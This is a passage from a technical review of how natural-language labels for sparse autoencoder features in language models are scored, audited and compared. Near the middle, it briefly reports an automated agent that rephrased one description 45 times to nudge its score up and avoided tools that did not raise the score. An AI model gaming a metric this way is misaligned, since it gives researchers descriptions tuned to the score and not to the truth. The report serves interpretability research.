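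The research group EleutherAI discussed the same problem in a 2024 blog post about an earlier version of the process. The post gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad for this feature, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. Simulation tends to under-penalize the broad description, since a scorer that marks every "stop" can still get a high correlation. Random negatives also do little to reveal that the description is too broad, because few of them contain "stop".

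EleutherAI proposed using passages that activate other features with similar decoder directions as harder negatives. Such features often fire on the same text, which the method did not yet properly account for. The group also asked a model to write ten sentences from each description and counted how many activated the feature. Many descriptions produced few or no sentences that did, perhaps because the descriptions left out necessary context or because the model wrote poor examples.

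Real scorers can do worse than the hypothetical one. EleutherAI inspected individual features and found that the scorer, Llama-3 70B, mostly failed to reject wrongly marked excerpts in fuzzing, even though the wrong marks were on random tokens.

Random negatives also help explain why Tian and colleagues found features that scored high on interpretability but failed to fire on many passages resembling the features' own examples. Detection takes its positive cases from text in which the feature fires. A similar passage in which the feature does not fire can lower the description's score only if it is sampled as a negative, and random sampling rarely finds one.

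### How repeatable the scores are

A description's score also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the feature. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured this on roughly 250 features per experiment from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one part of the process at a time and checked whether features kept their scores. Their measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

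$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

A value below 0.5 counts as poor. Each cell gives Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw of excerpts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
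| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Detection was the steadiest score overall, but even its values varied considerably when the excerpts changed. Fuzzing was unreliable throughout, including when only the wording of the description changed. Average scores don't show this instability. Mean detection on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections, but the ten best-scoring features on one draw of excerpts overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance.

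The ICC can be low partly because features have similar scores, since even small errors then make up much of the variance. A feature may also have a different role in computer code than in Wikipedia articles, but scores were unstable even between two collections of general web text. The experiments used one layer of each model and one scorer, Gemini Flash, so scores could be more stable in other set-ups.

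These results make it risky to compare scores from different papers, or to conclude from one feature's score that its label is adequate. Comparing two descriptions of the same feature on the same passages is safer, because any difference in score can't be due to different passages. Repeating the comparison on new passages is still wise, as is rewording the descriptions if the scores come from fuzzing.

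### Where automated labelling fails

A low score may reflect a problem with the description or with the feature. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a system to help experts tell which, and tested it on all 16,384 features of a dictionary for layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Three language models had described each feature. Three experts compared these descriptions with activating passages, sorted some features by hand, and used a classifier to extend their judgements to the rest.

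In their final counts, the experts classified 45% to 51% of features as "Well-Explained" and 43% to 46% as "Noisy Activation", which means the feature's passages show no coherent pattern. The descriptions missed a visible pattern for only 5% to 9% of features. The experts disagreed about what those descriptions had missed. One counted 70 cases of "Missed Syntax" and 731 of "Missed Context", while another counted 1,187 and 243.

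"Missed Syntax" covers surface patterns such as shared word parts, and "Missed Context" covers topic, domain or tone, so neither category is mainly about grammar, despite the names. The agreement feature in Pythia-70m fits neither well. An expert who saw only unrelated nouns such as "cabinet" and "park" might reasonably call it noisy, so the noisy category could contain relational features that nobody recognised. Kim and colleagues note that features defined by their effect on the output may need a separate category.

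To check the experts, one of Kim's colleagues and a language model relabelled 233 of the hand-sorted features. Measured against these new labels, the experts' labels had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for all the categories) of 0.60 to 0.65. The classifier's labels scored only 0.23 to 0.29, so the counts for the whole dictionary are rough. The 233 features were mostly ambiguous, which made them hard for the classifier.

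A procedure that sorted features only by their automatic scores and similarities put 58% of the noisy features in "Well-Explained" and recognised only 10% as noisy, while the experts recognised 67% to 87%. A good score was therefore weak evidence that a person would find the pattern in the text.

Scoring features one at a time also did not reveal an error involving a pair of features. One feature fired on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. The descriptions looked right until an expert read the two features' passages side by side. Testing the description "words starting with 'sta'" requires passages with "state" as hard negatives.

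In a smaller review posted on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne examined Delphi's descriptions of the first 50 features in a dictionary for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. They judged 19 inadequate: 7 were too broad or too narrow, 7 described the input to a feature better explained by its output, 3 were unclear or too long, and 2 were wrong. One of the wrong descriptions was "short substrings", for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u".

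### Features better described by what they do

Descriptions of a feature's output need a different test. Paulo and colleagues cite *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang and colleagues, 2023) as showing that existing scores don't capture how well a description predicts the effect of intervening on a neuron.

EleutherAI describes a feature in Pythia-70m that fires on function words and punctuation marks with nothing obvious in common but promotes "her", "she" and "herself". The explainer could describe the feature only when given this list of promoted words. Detection and fuzzing are poor tests of the resulting description, "promotes gendered pronouns", because the scorer would have to identify where Pythia is about to predict a pronoun.

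Gur-Arieh and colleagues avoid this by asking a judge to match descriptions to text generated while they amplify the feature. Paulo and colleagues' intervention score is similar. They generate text $i$ while intervening on the feature and text $g$ without the intervention, and measure how much more likely a scorer finds the description $z$ after reading $i$:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid g)\big]$$

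In layer 32 of Gemma-2-9B, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. One such feature makes the model write words related to reputation but has no simple trigger, and its detection score is 0.6. Some features that seem uninterpretable from their activating text may therefore have easily described effects.

### Describing a feature from its direction

Some newer systems write descriptions without reading any activating text. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a language model to turn a feature's decoder direction into a phrase. They add the direction to the model's residual stream at a few positions in a fixed prompt, and train the later layers to produce an existing description of the feature. They do this partly because descriptions written from activating text can be too broad, a criticism they attribute to *Revising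 and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025).

The training descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, after a filter had removed the weaker ones. On 1,000 new features that passed the same filter, the best version agreed with Neuronpedia 52.3% of the time. Neuronpedia's descriptions were themselves inferred from text, so agreement doesn't show that either description is correct.

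Where SAEVerbalizer's description differed from Neuronpedia's, it was sometimes closer to a word label. For a feature that Neuronpedia describes as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", SAEVerbalizer gave "forever", the token on which the feature was consistently most active. For another feature it gave "gu- prefix", which fits "guarana", "gucci" and "guillaume". The plainer labels are better here, because the longer description of the first feature named a theme instead of the word. But Meng and colleagues selected these cases. The system also receives only the decoder direction, so it has to infer what activates the feature from patterns in its training data.

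He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, start in much the same way, then train their system further using the feature's activations. The system writes several candidate descriptions of a feature, and another model writes texts to match each one. A candidate's score is the feature's highest activation in those texts. They then train the system to prefer high-scoring candidates to plausible-sounding ones that score lower, and repeat the process once.

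At two layers of Gemma-2-9B, texts written from the new descriptions activated the feature 46.1% and 54.5% of the time, compared with 21.0% and 27.8% for Neuronpedia's default descriptions. Part of the gain came from better use of the context around a word. GPT-5 had wrongly described one Llama-3.1-8B feature as "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'", and a text written to match did not activate it. SAEExplainer described the feature more concretely, as film titles that include the word "Hates", and a text with three such titles activated it strongly.

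This training does little to discourage descriptions that are too narrow. A candidate's score is the maximum over several texts, so a description can score well by covering one strong trigger, even if it omits many others. The new descriptions are more distinctive, though. Among 2,000 features in layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, the measured rate at which dissimilar features had similar descriptions fell from 15.9% to 3.7%.

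It is unclear whether middle layers are especially hard to describe. SAEExplainer's scores on Gemma-2-9B peaked 30% of the way through the network and dipped at the halfway point. SAEVerbalizer's agreement with Neuronpedia mostly fell with depth, while Paulo and colleagues found lower scores in the earliest layers and little change after that. These studies used different models and measures, and a dip in one describer's scores may be due to that describer's weaknesses.

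### Generated text and natural language autoencoders

A model can write text that activates a direction instead of describing the direction. *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) trains a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to do this. The copy's reward is the highest cosine similarity between the given direction and the original model's vectors on the text. Anyone can check the result by running the text through the original model.

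At least one of eight generated texts activated the target feature for 89% of 512 features in layer 42. In a further analysis, the method failed on 29% of features for lists and tables, but on only 0.1% of topic features. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suggest that a direction may not fully determine the context in which its feature fires. If so, any system that reads only the direction will be better at topics than at layout or position.

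Descriptions were also worse when they were based on generated text. A scorer using them recognised 38% of new activating passages, compared with 71% when the descriptions were based on passages from a text collection. The generated texts were less varied, and the descriptions were correspondingly narrow.

Natural language autoencoders describe whole activation vectors instead of single features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. One turns a vector $h$ into a few paragraphs of text, and the other rebuilds the vector as $\hat{h}$ from that text alone. The measure of success is the share of variance that survives the round trip:

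$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average vector. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions can cover much more than the current token. When Claude Opus 4.6 was continuing a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it", the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit, and the model then ended the second line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, rebuilt the vector from each version, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model changed its rhyme accordingly about half the time. The label "line break" would have left out the planned rhyme.

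The descriptions also contain confabulations, which are false statements about the text. For a passage about a dynasty, for example, a description may name a king whom the passage never mentions. The themes are usually right even when the details are wrong, and a statement that recurs at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) reports that the rate of false statements does not fall as training continues. One possible reason is that the reward measures only how close the rebuilt vector is to the original. If two kings of the same dynasty lead to similar vectors, naming the wrong one barely lowers the reward.

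### What the extra words add

None of these studies directly measures the balance between structure and topic in longer descriptions. Their examples suggest that length is a poor guide to this balance. Parkhamchuk and Payne replaced an 89-word description that listed days of the week and time ranges with "temporal information in formal event announcements". Paulo and colleagues give a long description of a first-layer feature as proper and common nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts, with several further qualifications. It scored 0.68 on detection and 0.56 on fuzzing. A much shorter description, "a pronoun that signals the start of a quotation or dialogue", includes the pronoun's position in the text and scored 0.90 and 0.82.

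Automatic scores can also penalise correct detail. For 27 features, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared Delphi's descriptions with ones by human experts, who could test their own sentences and amplify features. The experts' descriptions averaged 58.0% on detection and 58.9% on fuzzing, while Delphi's averaged 85.1% and 78.8%. The experts may sometimes have been wrong, but in one case the scorer seems to have been at fault. Delphi described a feature as the phrase "so far" and scored 97.5% on detection, while the expert's description, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Every passage that fits the short description also fits the long one, and few random passages contain the added phrases, so a scorer that applied both literally should have given them similar scores.

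Parkhamchuk and Payne also built an automated agent that could run experiments on features, and observed how it responded to these incentives. On one feature, it tested four theories and then, without investigating further, rephrased its description 45 times to raise the score by about 2%. It seldom used its tool for finding a feature's effects on the output, because describing those effects did not raise the score.

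A better check on a longer description is to remove one clause at a time and rescore it on passages that vary only what the clause mentions. In the cabinet example, if "a noun between a plural subject and its verb" were shortened to "a noun between a subject and its verb", the scorer could not distinguish "The keys to the cabinet are" from "The key to the cabinet is". Its score on those pairs would fall from 85% to 50%, which would show that the word "plural" makes the description more accurate.

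## How many features only track the current token

A word label is enough to describe a feature that responds to one word wherever it occurs. If most features in a dictionary do this, word labels leave out little overall, even though they fail for the agreement feature in Pythia-70m. Estimates of the share of features that respond to a single word this way range from well under 1% to almost half, mainly because researchers count different things.

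### Dictionaries for untrained transformers

A transformer with random weights has learned no grammar, word senses or topics, so an SAE trained on it shows what token identity can produce by itself. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the trained models, the same models before training, and two versions in which they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, one of which kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they ran the trained models with a new random vector for every occurrence of a token, so that "bank" no longer had a consistent embedding.

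They sampled 100 features from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B describe them, and scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped, while those for the control were near chance. The random models scored relatively low at the smallest sizes. Bricken and colleagues had also found that such scores separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

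Features from random models can score well by tracking a single word. One feature from layer 12 of the untrained Pythia-6.9B fires on "trainers" in all three of its top passages, including one about Asics shoes. Its description mentions people who train others, units of measurement and abbreviations, but the word "trainers" would have been a better label.

A random network can have such features because it gives every occurrence of a token the same starting vector. Suppose the vectors entering a layer are sparse sums of directions, $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

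$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The sparse code $z$ stays the same when the directions change, so an SAE could still find it. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random networks only preserve this sparse structure or add to it.

### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues expected the trained models to have more abstract features, so they also measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over the vocabulary. Let $A_i(v)$ be the total activation of feature $i$ on token $v$ in its top passages. Its token entropy is

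$$H_i = -\sum_v \pi_i(v) \ln \pi_i(v), \qquad \pi_i(v) = \frac{A_i(v)}{\sum_{v'} A_i(v')}$$

A feature with 95% of its activation on "papers" and 5% on "paper" has an entropy of about 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20. A feature with 25% on each of "cabinet", "park", "drawer" and "kitchen" has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39. Raising $e$ to the entropy gives the number of equally active tokens that would have the same entropy, which is about 1.2 for the first feature and 4 for the second.

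Average entropy rose with depth in the trained models but not in the random ones, where it was usually lower. The average description scores had not shown this difference. In the random models, features with higher entropy tended to have worse descriptions. This link was weaker in the trained Pythia-6.9B, where some features fired on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

Rising entropy shows that features in later layers respond to more varied tokens, but not that they depend on context. A feature for "weeks", "months" and "years" has higher entropy than one for "weeks" alone, yet a list of those three words may describe it completely.

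### Random directions and random seeds

Feature descriptions can also score well when the model is trained but the dictionary is partly random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on Gemma-2-2B whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. Its descriptions scored 0.88 on a detection test, compared with 0.90 for an unrestricted SAE. This restriction still leaves room for learning, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to a random vector can also have a cosine of 0.6 to a useful one. But even when they fixed the encoder directions at random values, about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

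Whether a feature reappears when training starts from different random values is a more demanding test. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature whose direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with it:

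$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}$$

About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in 5% or fewer. These shares depend on the type of SAE. With an ordinary ReLU SAE, 81% were stable and 0.3% were unstable, but its reconstructions were worse.

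The unstable features mostly tracked spelling, punctuation or formatting. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of their descriptions, compared with 32.0% for stable features. Removing unstable features also harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features.

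When the experiment was repeated on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, but detection scores could stay high. Measuring stability can therefore reveal a problem that description scores don't. It doesn't separate features that use context from those that don't, since some stable features respond to a single word or a few synonyms.

### Why common tokens take up so many features

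Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, argue that ordinary SAEs learn many token features because of an imbalance in their training data. SAE training minimises the average error over all positions in the text. If a context $c$ occurs with frequency $p(c)$, the reconstruction part of the loss is

$$L = \sum_c p(c)\, \|x_c - \hat{x}_c\|^2$$

A small improvement on a common context can therefore lower the loss more than a large improvement on a rare one. Long contexts rarely repeat exactly, but single tokens and short sequences often do. *Tokenized SAEs*, a longer post with the same title, reports that about 2,000 short sequences in a large collection of web text can be over-represented by more than a million to one.

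A model's vectors can depend heavily on the most recent tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm compared the vector at the end of a 128-token passage with the vectors the model computes for each vocabulary item alone. In every layer and model they tested, the closest match was the passage's last token, or a near-identical variant, more than 20% of the time. In GPT-2-small, the last three tokens were generally enough to produce a vector similar to the one for the full passage.

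The SAEs they examined also reconstructed common tokens more accurately than rare ones, as the imbalance would predict. Common tokens could be easier to reconstruct for other reasons, but an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues supports the imbalance explanation. They built artificial vectors from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Three of the four SAE designs they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent, while explaining 71% of the variance. The fourth design recovered 43% of the features.

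The sparsity penalty may favour simple cues even when frequency is not a factor. Ma and colleagues imagine a vector with two parts, a fixed cue of size $a$ in one direction, such as the word "wait", and a varied part of size $b$ spread over $m$ other directions. A typical coordinate of the varied part has size $b/\sqrt{m}$. If the dictionary's directions are perpendicular and the penalty has weight $\lambda$, the best code for each coordinate $h_i$ is

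$$z_i = \mathrm{sign}(h_i)\,\max\big(|h_i| - \lambda/2,\; 0\big)$$

With $a = b = 1$, $m = 100$ and $\lambda = 0.6$, the code keeps the cue at 0.7. The other coordinates are typically about 0.1, so nearly all of them become zero, even though together they were as large as the cue. This simplified model omits much of real SAE training, but it shows how a dictionary could keep "wait" and lose the reasoning that usually accompanies it.

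### Counts for a GPT-2 dictionary

Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35% to 45% of the features in a public set of GPT-2-small dictionaries rebuild common single tokens, and that almost 70% rebuild common pairs. For layer 8, they ran each vocabulary item through the model by itself and found that 76% of the features fired on at least one token. They then used these results to predict the tokens on which each feature fires in longer text. The strongest token was a correct prediction for 39% of the features that had fired (about 30% of all features in the layer), and at least one token was correct for 66% (about 50% of all features).

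They also labelled the first 21 features in this dictionary by hand. Nine responded to a single token, such as "told", "example" or "With", and four to a set of tokens, such as "weeks", "months" and "years". Another fired on whatever token came after "sorry" or "apologize". It belongs with the token-pair features, and a list of the tokens it fires on would not explain it. Because checking a pair requires looking at the previous token, the estimate of almost 70% for pairs is not evidence that word labels suffice.

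The other 24% of layer-8 features fired on no token presented alone. They may need earlier words, but the post notes that a feature could also fail to fire because it depends on position or on repeated text. Liu and colleagues describe a layer-18 feature that clearly depends on an earlier word. It was inactive on all 255,994 tokens they tried, but 39 of those tokens activated it when "Despite" came before them.

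### A lookup table for tokens

If token features exist mainly to rebuild common tokens, giving the SAE another way to do this should make room for other features. Dooms and Wilhelm added a table $T$ with one vector for each vocabulary item. When the current token is $t$, the decoder adds that token's vector to the usual sum:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + T_t$$

Each table entry starts from the vector the model computes for that token alone, and training adjusts the entry. The encoder still receives the whole vector, so features can respond to the current token, but they are no longer needed to reconstruct the part that is always the same for that token.

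On layer 8 of GPT-2-small, these tokenized SAEs reached the same reconstruction quality with about 25% fewer active features. Fewer than 5% of their features fired strongly on any token shown on its own. Dooms and Wilhelm also cut the start off each feature's top passage to find the shortest ending that still activated the feature, and tokenized SAEs had more features that needed at least three tokens. They also tended to have more features that never fired, which could slightly distort comparisons of percentages.

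Dooms and Wilhelm rated 20 features from each of five dictionaries without knowing which dictionary each came from. They scored complexity from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep semantic patterns) and consistency from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (a pattern with no exceptions). "Top-k" SAEs keep a fixed number of features active at each position.

| Dictionary | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
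| Public GPT-2-small SAE | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Standard SAE | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| Standard SAE with table | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Top-k SAE | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Top-k SAE with table | 4.2 | 3.0 |

Adding the table raised complexity for both designs, but 20 features per dictionary is a small sample, and Dooms and Wilhelm call the results preliminary. The public SAE scored 2.5 without a table, so other differences between dictionaries also affect complexity.

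### A strict test for single-token features

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, set a much higher bar and applied it to 3.9 million features from six models. For each feature they took the 20 top activating tokens. If the two highest activations are $v_1$ and $v_2$, and $n$ is the number of the 20 slots filled by the most frequent token and its variants, then

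$$\mathrm{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}, \qquad \mathrm{purity} = \frac{n}{20}$$

Cho and colleagues require a feature to have a gap of at least 0.3, a purity of at least 0.6, and a token that is a complete word. For example, a feature with top activations of 10 and 6, and with forms of "park" in 15 slots, has a gap of 0.4 and a purity of 0.75, so it meets the first two requirements. They report that 364 features in GPT-2-small, or 1.48%, meet all three. But they divided the count for all 12 layers by the 24,576 features in one layer. Dividing by the features in all 12 layers gives 0.12%.

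| Minimum gap | Minimum purity | Complete words only | Features | Reported share | Share of all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | No | 7,171 | 29.2% | 2.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | No | 4,227 | 17.2% | 1.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Yes | 364 | 1.48% | 0.12% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | Yes | 148 | 0.60% | 0.05% |

The complete-word rule removes more than 90% of the features that pass the other two rules. The gap rule may also exclude features that respond steadily to one word. The purity formula counts repeated tokens, which suggests that a feature's top activations can include separate occurrences of the same word. If so, a feature whose top activations are 10 and 9.8, both on "recipe", has a gap of 0.02 and fails the gap rule.

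Of the 364 features that pass the test, 331 (91%) are in layer 0. In these dictionaries, layer 0 comes before any attention, so its features can depend only on the token and its position, but only 1.35% of all layer 0 features pass. The test therefore selects features with an unusually sharp peak on one word and misses most features that ignore context.

Word labels suit the features that pass the current-token test. The logit lens ranks the top activating token first for 89% of them, compared with 12% of other features. Their automatic descriptions contain that token 64% of the time, compared with 8% for the others, so about a third of the descriptions do not contain the exact word.

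### Removing single-token features

To test whether such features affect the model's output, Cho and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured the change in the model's score for the feature's token. They selected these features by a different rule, based on how close a feature's direction is to the nearest token embedding and how much farther it is from the next nearest. This rule can select at most 1% of a layer's features, so its counts can't be used to estimate how common single-token features are.

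Across seven combinations of model and dictionary, removing the features lowered the token's score significantly more than removing comparison features of similar strength in 178 of 208 layers. The drops were often small. The median was 0.0024 for Gemma-2-2B with the public Gemma Scope dictionaries and 0.37 for Llama-3.1-8B with the Llama Scope ones. In Gemma-2-2B, the average drop was about 13 times as large in the last quarter of the layers as in the first.

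When a feature is removed, other features may still carry the same token. Cho and colleagues counted a token as recovered if its logit-lens rank at the same layer was no more than twice its rank before the removal. This happened for 96% to 98% of features in the Llama Scope dictionaries, but for only 62% to 71% in the Gemma Scope ones. They attribute the difference to how the dictionaries were trained, but the dictionaries also come from different models. On the same two Gemma-2 models, recovery for 627 matched tokens was nearly equal for Gemma Scope and BatchTopK dictionaries (65.6% and 67.5%). Removing the BatchTopK features disturbed later layers almost twice as much, so two features with the same one-word label can have different effects.

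### Why the counts differ

The table sets the main counts side by side.

| Source | Features examined | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dooms and Wilhelm | Public GPT-2-small SAE, layer 8 | Fires on some token presented alone | 76% |
| Dooms and Wilhelm | Public GPT-2-small SAEs | Rebuilds a common single token | 35–45% |
| *Tokenized SAEs* | Other GPT-2-small SAEs, layer 8 | Resembles a vector in the lookup table | About 25% in the largest, up to 66% in smaller ones |
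| Cho and colleagues | Public GPT-2-small SAEs, all layers | Passes the gap, purity and complete-word rules | 0.12% |
| Ma and colleagues | Top candidates for "reasoning" features | Fires more when a few associated tokens are inserted | 45–90% |

Cho and colleagues studied the same public set of dictionaries as the first two sources, so differences between dictionaries can't explain the gap between their counts. In layer 8, only one of 24,576 features passes the strict test for single-token features, while Dooms and Wilhelm found nine among the first 21 by hand. The definition must account for nearly all of that difference. The looser counts are more useful for estimating how often a word label is a reasonable first description. They suggest that it is for roughly a third to a half of the features in that layer. This range may not hold for larger models, and the count by Ma and colleagues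 can't be used to extend it because it covers only candidate reasoning features.

Even the looser counts overstate how often a word label is complete, because a feature can fire on only one token and still depend on context. For example, some features fire on "the" only in mathematical writing. One of the single-token features that Cho and colleagues found fires on "al", and its automatic description is "et al. citation abbreviation". If that description is right, the feature fires on "al" only when "et" comes before it.

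A better measure would compare occurrences of the same token in different contexts. For a feature's activation $f$ and the current token $t$, the variance splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid t]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid t)\big]$$

A feature's variance can be split into a part that the current token predicts and a part that varies between occurrences of the same token. Suppose "bank" makes up 1% of a text, and a feature fires only on the half of its occurrences that are about rivers, always at strength 10. The feature's variance is 0.4975, of which the token accounts for 0.2475, or about half. Its token entropy is zero because it fires on only one token, but a reader who used the label "bank" to predict when it fires would be wrong for half of the word's occurrences.

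## Constructed sentences that test word sense and syntax

Occurrences of one token in natural text are hard to compare because they usually differ in several ways at once. If a feature fires on "cabinet" in one passage and not in another, the two passages may differ in topic, grammar and length. Researchers can avoid this by writing their own sentences. They change the sense or structure while keeping the words, or change the words while keeping the structure, and see which changes affect the feature's activation.

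The table shows what three labels predict about a feature on the last noun of each phrase. A subject is "pending" if its verb has not yet appeared.

| Phrase | "'Cabinet', singular or plural" | "Plural noun" | "The pending subject is plural" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| The keys to the cabinet | Active | Inactive | Active |
| The key to the cabinets | Active | Active | Inactive |
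| The keys to the cabinets | Active | Active | Active |
| The men in the park | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

Testing only "the key to the cabinet" and "the keys to the cabinets" would not distinguish the last two labels, because the labels agree on both phrases, but adding "the keys to the cabinet" would. "The men in the park" has the same structure as that third phrase but different nouns, so a feature that stays active there can't be tracking the word "cabinet".

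### One word in two senses

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tested whether SAE features separate the senses of a word. Their benchmark has 1,112 pairs of contexts that share a target word, which is always a single token in GPT-2-small. In half the pairs, the word has the same meaning in both contexts. In the other half, it has different meanings, as in "The astronauts walked in outer space without a tether" and "The space between his teeth". For each context, they found the feature that was most active on the target word. Ideally, the two contexts have the same top feature when the word's meaning is the same and different top features when it differs.

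Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs with the same top feature, and specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs with different top features. Either can be high in a useless dictionary. If the top feature were random, specificity would be close to 100% and recall close to zero. If every word had one feature that was always on top, recall would be 100% and specificity zero. Both dictionaries would have an accuracy of about 50%, but the second would have an F1 score of 0.67, although it can't separate any senses. Minegishi and colleagues recommend F1 and accuracy as safer scores to use alone, but F1, unlike accuracy, favours word features.

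Accuracy rose with the size of the dictionary and levelled off at about 49,000 features. ReLU dictionaries had a higher F1 than two newer designs developed to reconstruct activations better at a given sparsity. Specificity increased from around the sixth of GPT-2-small's 12 layers and was higher for attention outputs than for MLP outputs or the residual stream. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that deeper layers and attention help distinguish senses. This is plausible because attention brings in context, but the number of active features also rose with depth, which alone could raise specificity by making the top feature less stable. Attention outputs had a lower F1, so their top features also changed more often when the meaning stayed the same.

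Minegishi and colleagues also applied the logit lens to some of the top features. For "space" in the astronaut sentence, the top feature promoted "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity", and for "space" as the gap between teeth, it promoted "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated". But for "ball" in the sense of a dance, the top feature promoted "oons", "istics" and "oon", which turn "ball" into "balloons", "ballistics" and "balloon", so it seems to track spelling. The benchmark extends the evidence from BERT's feature for "left" to many words. Where a feature follows a word's sense, the word with a short gloss, such as "space (astronomy)", is probably an adequate label.

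### Pairs for 145 linguistic categories

In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) built sentence pairs for a much wider range of categories. They took 99 English and 46 Chinese categories from textbooks and grouped them under morphology (such as the past tense), syntax (relative clauses), semantics (similes) and pragmatics (politeness). Each category has 50 sentences that contain it and 50 minimally edited versions that do not. For the linking verb "be", one pair is "My grandmother was a nurse" and "My grandmother worked as a nurse".

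They ran the sentences through Llama-3.1-8B, with an SAE at each of its 32 layers, and counted a feature as on if its activation reached a threshold. Let $Z^{(1)}$ be 1 if the feature is on in the sentence with the category, and $Z^{(0)}$ be 1 if it is on in the edited version. The probabilities of sufficiency and necessity are

$$PS = P(Z^{(1)} = 1 \mid Z^{(0)} = 0), \qquad PN = P(Z^{(0)} = 0 \mid Z^{(1)} = 1)$$

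Suppose a feature is off in 40 of the 50 edited sentences, and adding the category turns it on in 32 of those 40. Then $PS$ is 0.8. If the feature is on in 40 of the sentences with the category, including those 32, $PN$ is also 0.8. Jing and colleagues ranked features by the harmonic mean of the two values and had GPT-4o check whether the top ten matched the category. Three linguists reviewed 290 of these judgements and agreed with 279.

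For the selected English features, average sufficiency ranged from 0.73 for morphology to 0.79 for syntax, and average necessity from 0.80 to 0.87. In a further check, a past-tense feature was active in all 80 past-tense sentences and in none of the sentences with the endings "-er", "-ing", "-less" or "-ness". A feature for intransitive verbs was active in 74 of 80 sentences with such verbs and in none with transitive, linking or modal verbs.

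These results don't rule out word labels. The sentences for a category vary in their other words, so a feature for "nurse" would fail the test for linking verbs. A feature for "is" and "was" would pass, because the edit removes exactly those words. Some edits also change more than the category. "He was able to stabilize the situation" becomes "He was able to stable the situation", so a feature for verbs after "to" could pass as one for verb-forming suffixes. (*Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) uses ungrammatical sentences deliberately, with pairs covering 13 phenomena, to look for features that respond to broken rules.)

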